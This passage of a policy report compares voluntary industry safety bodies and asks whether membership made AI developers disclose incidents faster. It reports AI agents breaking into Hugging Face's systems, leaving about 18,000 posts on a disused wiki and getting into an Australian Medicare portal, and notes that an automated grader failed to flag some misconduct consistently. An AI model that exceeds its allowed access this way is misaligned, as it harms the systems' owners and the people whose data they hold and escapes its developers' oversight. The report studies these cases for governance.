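
| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A minority of chemical firms, including many of the largest | In practice, all US nuclear plants |
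| Who checked | Each company assessed itself | Teams of experienced operators |
| Consequences of poor performance | Offers of help and pressure from other members | Possible loss of insurance or action by the regulator |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by government regulation |

Independent inspection and the threat of a real penalty most plausibly explain the difference. Inspectors could find a badly run plant, and its managers had good reason to fix it. King's later review of self-regulation supports this explanation, as he found that the more effective programmes use pressure from governments or campaign groups and have impartial checks, often by third parties.

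The inference is only moderately secure because the two industries differ in many ways, and we cannot tell which difference mattered most. INPO also had few members, and they competed less than chemical companies, so they had less to lose by helping one another. All the plants joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the regulator tightened its own rules after the accident. Rees's interviews help explain how the institute worked, but they don't measure how much safer it made the plants. The claim about insurance comes from Devanney's blog and deserves some caution.

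Frontier AI developers, like the nuclear operators, are few and share a reputation. But they compete much harder and do not share the cost of one another's accidents, and the Frontier Model Forum has no inspectors. In these respects, the Forum is closer to Responsible Care.

### How well AI companies kept a promise

The most detailed study of AI companies' pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023 onwards, including promises to test their models, share information about risks and protect their models' weights from theft. The study turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories.

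A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the remaining items. Many of the disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. For instance, the White House text did not specify what a company must do to "protect children".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir gets zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point for it.

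Scores were also low for rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) and for testing models by attacking them (35%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because their agreements gave a federal institute access to their models. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-made images and sound, is misleading because companies without models that generate images or sound got the points automatically.

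These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company might guard its weights well and say little about it, perhaps for security reasons. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that most companies could reveal more without helping anyone steal the weights, since for each indicator on weight security, at least one company had disclosed the information.

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, from summer 2026, also found companies' safety frameworks weak. An earlier sheet in the series (Future of Life Institute, 2025) is more useful for judging the Frontier Model Forum. It described the use of the Forum's information-sharing agreement as unclear. For Meta, a Forum member, it found no framework for reporting serious incidents and no commitment to notify governments when a model crosses a red line, so membership evidently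 did not require either.

### Careful firms may be likelier to join

The White House study seems to reflect well on the Forum, whose six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The scoring explains a small part of the gap, because companies could get a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Even if membership was worth two of the 30 points, it would explain less than 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

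The larger problem is selection bias. The Forum's entry rules select for capable companies that already have some safety practices, so its members differed from other developers before they joined. Such companies have more safety staff and face more questions from journalists and officials. Suppose one developer tests its models for eight weeks both before and after it joins, while a developer outside the Forum always tests for two. A comparison would show the member testing for six weeks longer, even though joining had changed nothing.

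Selection can also work in the other direction, as in Responsible Care, where the dirtier firms joined. A body with strict entry rules will probably attract careful firms, while one with few requirements may attract firms that want protection from criticism.

Membership in the Partnership on AI shows no such pattern. Apple, whose representative chaired the Partnership's board in 2024, got the lowest score, while Anthropic, which is not a partner today, came second. This is weak evidence against the Partnership, since Apple signed the White House commitments only in July 2024 and had less time to publish anything. But it suggests that membership is a poor guide to how much a company discloses.

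Like the White House study, the AI Safety Index grades companies but does not estimate what they would have done outside an industry body. A better study would follow companies before and after they join and compare them with similar companies that stay out. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, and xAI could serve as a comparison, but three companies are too few for a general conclusion. Researchers would also need dated records of each company's tests and safeguards, and companies rarely publish these.

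### Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and when

The agent incidents of 2026 allow a more direct test. OpenAI helped found the Forum, belongs to Partnership on AI and scored 100% for information sharing in the White House study. If membership makes companies quick to warn others, OpenAI should have been among the quickest.

| Incident | What happened | When OpenAI knew | Who heard, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
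| Hugging Face | Agents broke into the company's systems during a test in July | July | Hugging Face discovered it independently; OpenAI told the public on July 21 |
| German wiki | Agents left about 18,000 posts on a disused site earlier in the year | Weeks before confirming it, according to Reuters | The public, on September 5, after Reuters had reported it |
| Medicare statistics portal | An agent obtained non-public data on June 18 | By August 12 | An Australian agency, by email on September 10 |

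In the first case, Hugging Face's staff had already begun to contain the intrusion when OpenAI's staff contacted them. According to OpenAI's statement and its updates (OpenAI, 2026), the company told the maker of the software whose flaw the agents had used and was notifying the owners of other affected services. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, as outside reviewers. The statement does not mention the Forum, an ISAC or any other industry body.

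It is also unclear when OpenAI told the American authorities. The National (2026) asked in July whether OpenAI had told them, but the FBI declined to comment and OpenAI had not replied. According to Zvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the authorities before OpenAI disclosed its part.

OpenAI was slower to disclose the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that OpenAI had classed the episode as misalignment (a model acting in ways its developer did not want) and so had not followed the procedure it used for the security breach at Hugging Face. This explanation is believable, and it shows a practical problem with separating security incidents from safety failures. But Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that employees had known about the wiki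 for weeks, and OpenAI confirmed it only after the story became public.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case has the fullest public record, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent got into a government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

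OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 84 days after the breach. Its security team took up to 55 days to document the incident, which it found in a review of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to send the notice. A duty to report known incidents promptly could have shortened only the second period. To shorten the first, OpenAI would have needed to watch its agents more closely while they were running.

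The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. It then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The government caused some of the delay, but much less than OpenAI did. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

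OpenAI sent the known notice to Australia directly to the agency, not through an industry body. Whether OpenAI also warned the Forum's other members is not on the public record, but the Forum's exchange is confidential, so it may have done so privately. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it had reviewed its own records and found no unauthorised contact with the country's government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). A private warning could have prompted that review, but so could the news coverage or the inquiry itself.

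Services Australia cannot join the Forum, so the Forum would in any case have been the wrong channel for telling it about the incident. The Forum's information exchange could have helped other developers check whether their own agents had done something similar. An incident like this calls for warning both the victim and other developers, but the existing bodies were built mainly to warn developers.

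### Nineteen published cases

After the wiki story, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such incidents. It published six cases under the framework within two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16, its website described 19. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four newest reports all concerned events in June, three of which OpenAI had not noticed until August or September.

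Part of the failure was therefore that OpenAI did not know about several of these incidents for weeks or months. Members of an information-sharing agreement can share only what they know, so SAFA's planned rules on incident reporting would have the same gap unless they also set standards for monitoring.

OpenAI searched billions of runs and published what it found, so the count of 19 does not show that its agents behave worse than its competitors' agents. A company that searched less or published less would have a shorter list. The list is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether members of industry bodies have fewer incidents than other companies.

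### The defence of voluntary bodies

Supporters of voluntary bodies can argue that these bodies revise their advice faster than legislatures revise laws, that companies speak more freely when nobody compels them, and that the bodies' work provides a basis for later laws.

The evidence on speed is mixed. The Forum and FS-ISAC have added to their advice within months, while Partnership on AI has not visibly revised its synthetic media framework since 2023. Responsible Care had been running for more than a decade when its defender could point to outside verification, and that covered only its security programme. Voluntary bodies seem to be much slower to add checks on their own members than to add recommendations, though the chemical study suggests that such checks are the revisions that matter most.

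The Frontier Model Forum's candour argument for keeping voluntary sharing separate from formal reporting deserves more weight, and OpenAI's published cases lend it some support. They include passages in which a model questioned whether it had permission for what it was about to do, and one case in which OpenAI's own automated grader failed to flag the misconduct consistently. A company only filling in a compulsory form might have left out such details.

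But OpenAI began regular disclosure only after a victim had gone public and journalists had exposed another case. Outside pressure seems to have prompted this more than membership of any body did. The nuclear industry also shows that companies can keep sharing information privately under a strong regulator. Operators continued to let INPO's inspectors in even though the institute had twice passed its findings to the commission.

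The claim about later law has the best support. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use industry best practices, and OpenAI has turned parts of its voluntary safety approach into a Frontier Governance Framework that addresses specific regulatory obligations. Without written policies, companies would have found this harder and legislators would have had less to copy. But much of this material came from companies' own policies, which they might have written without joining an industry body. In Australia, it was the Medicare breach that strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.
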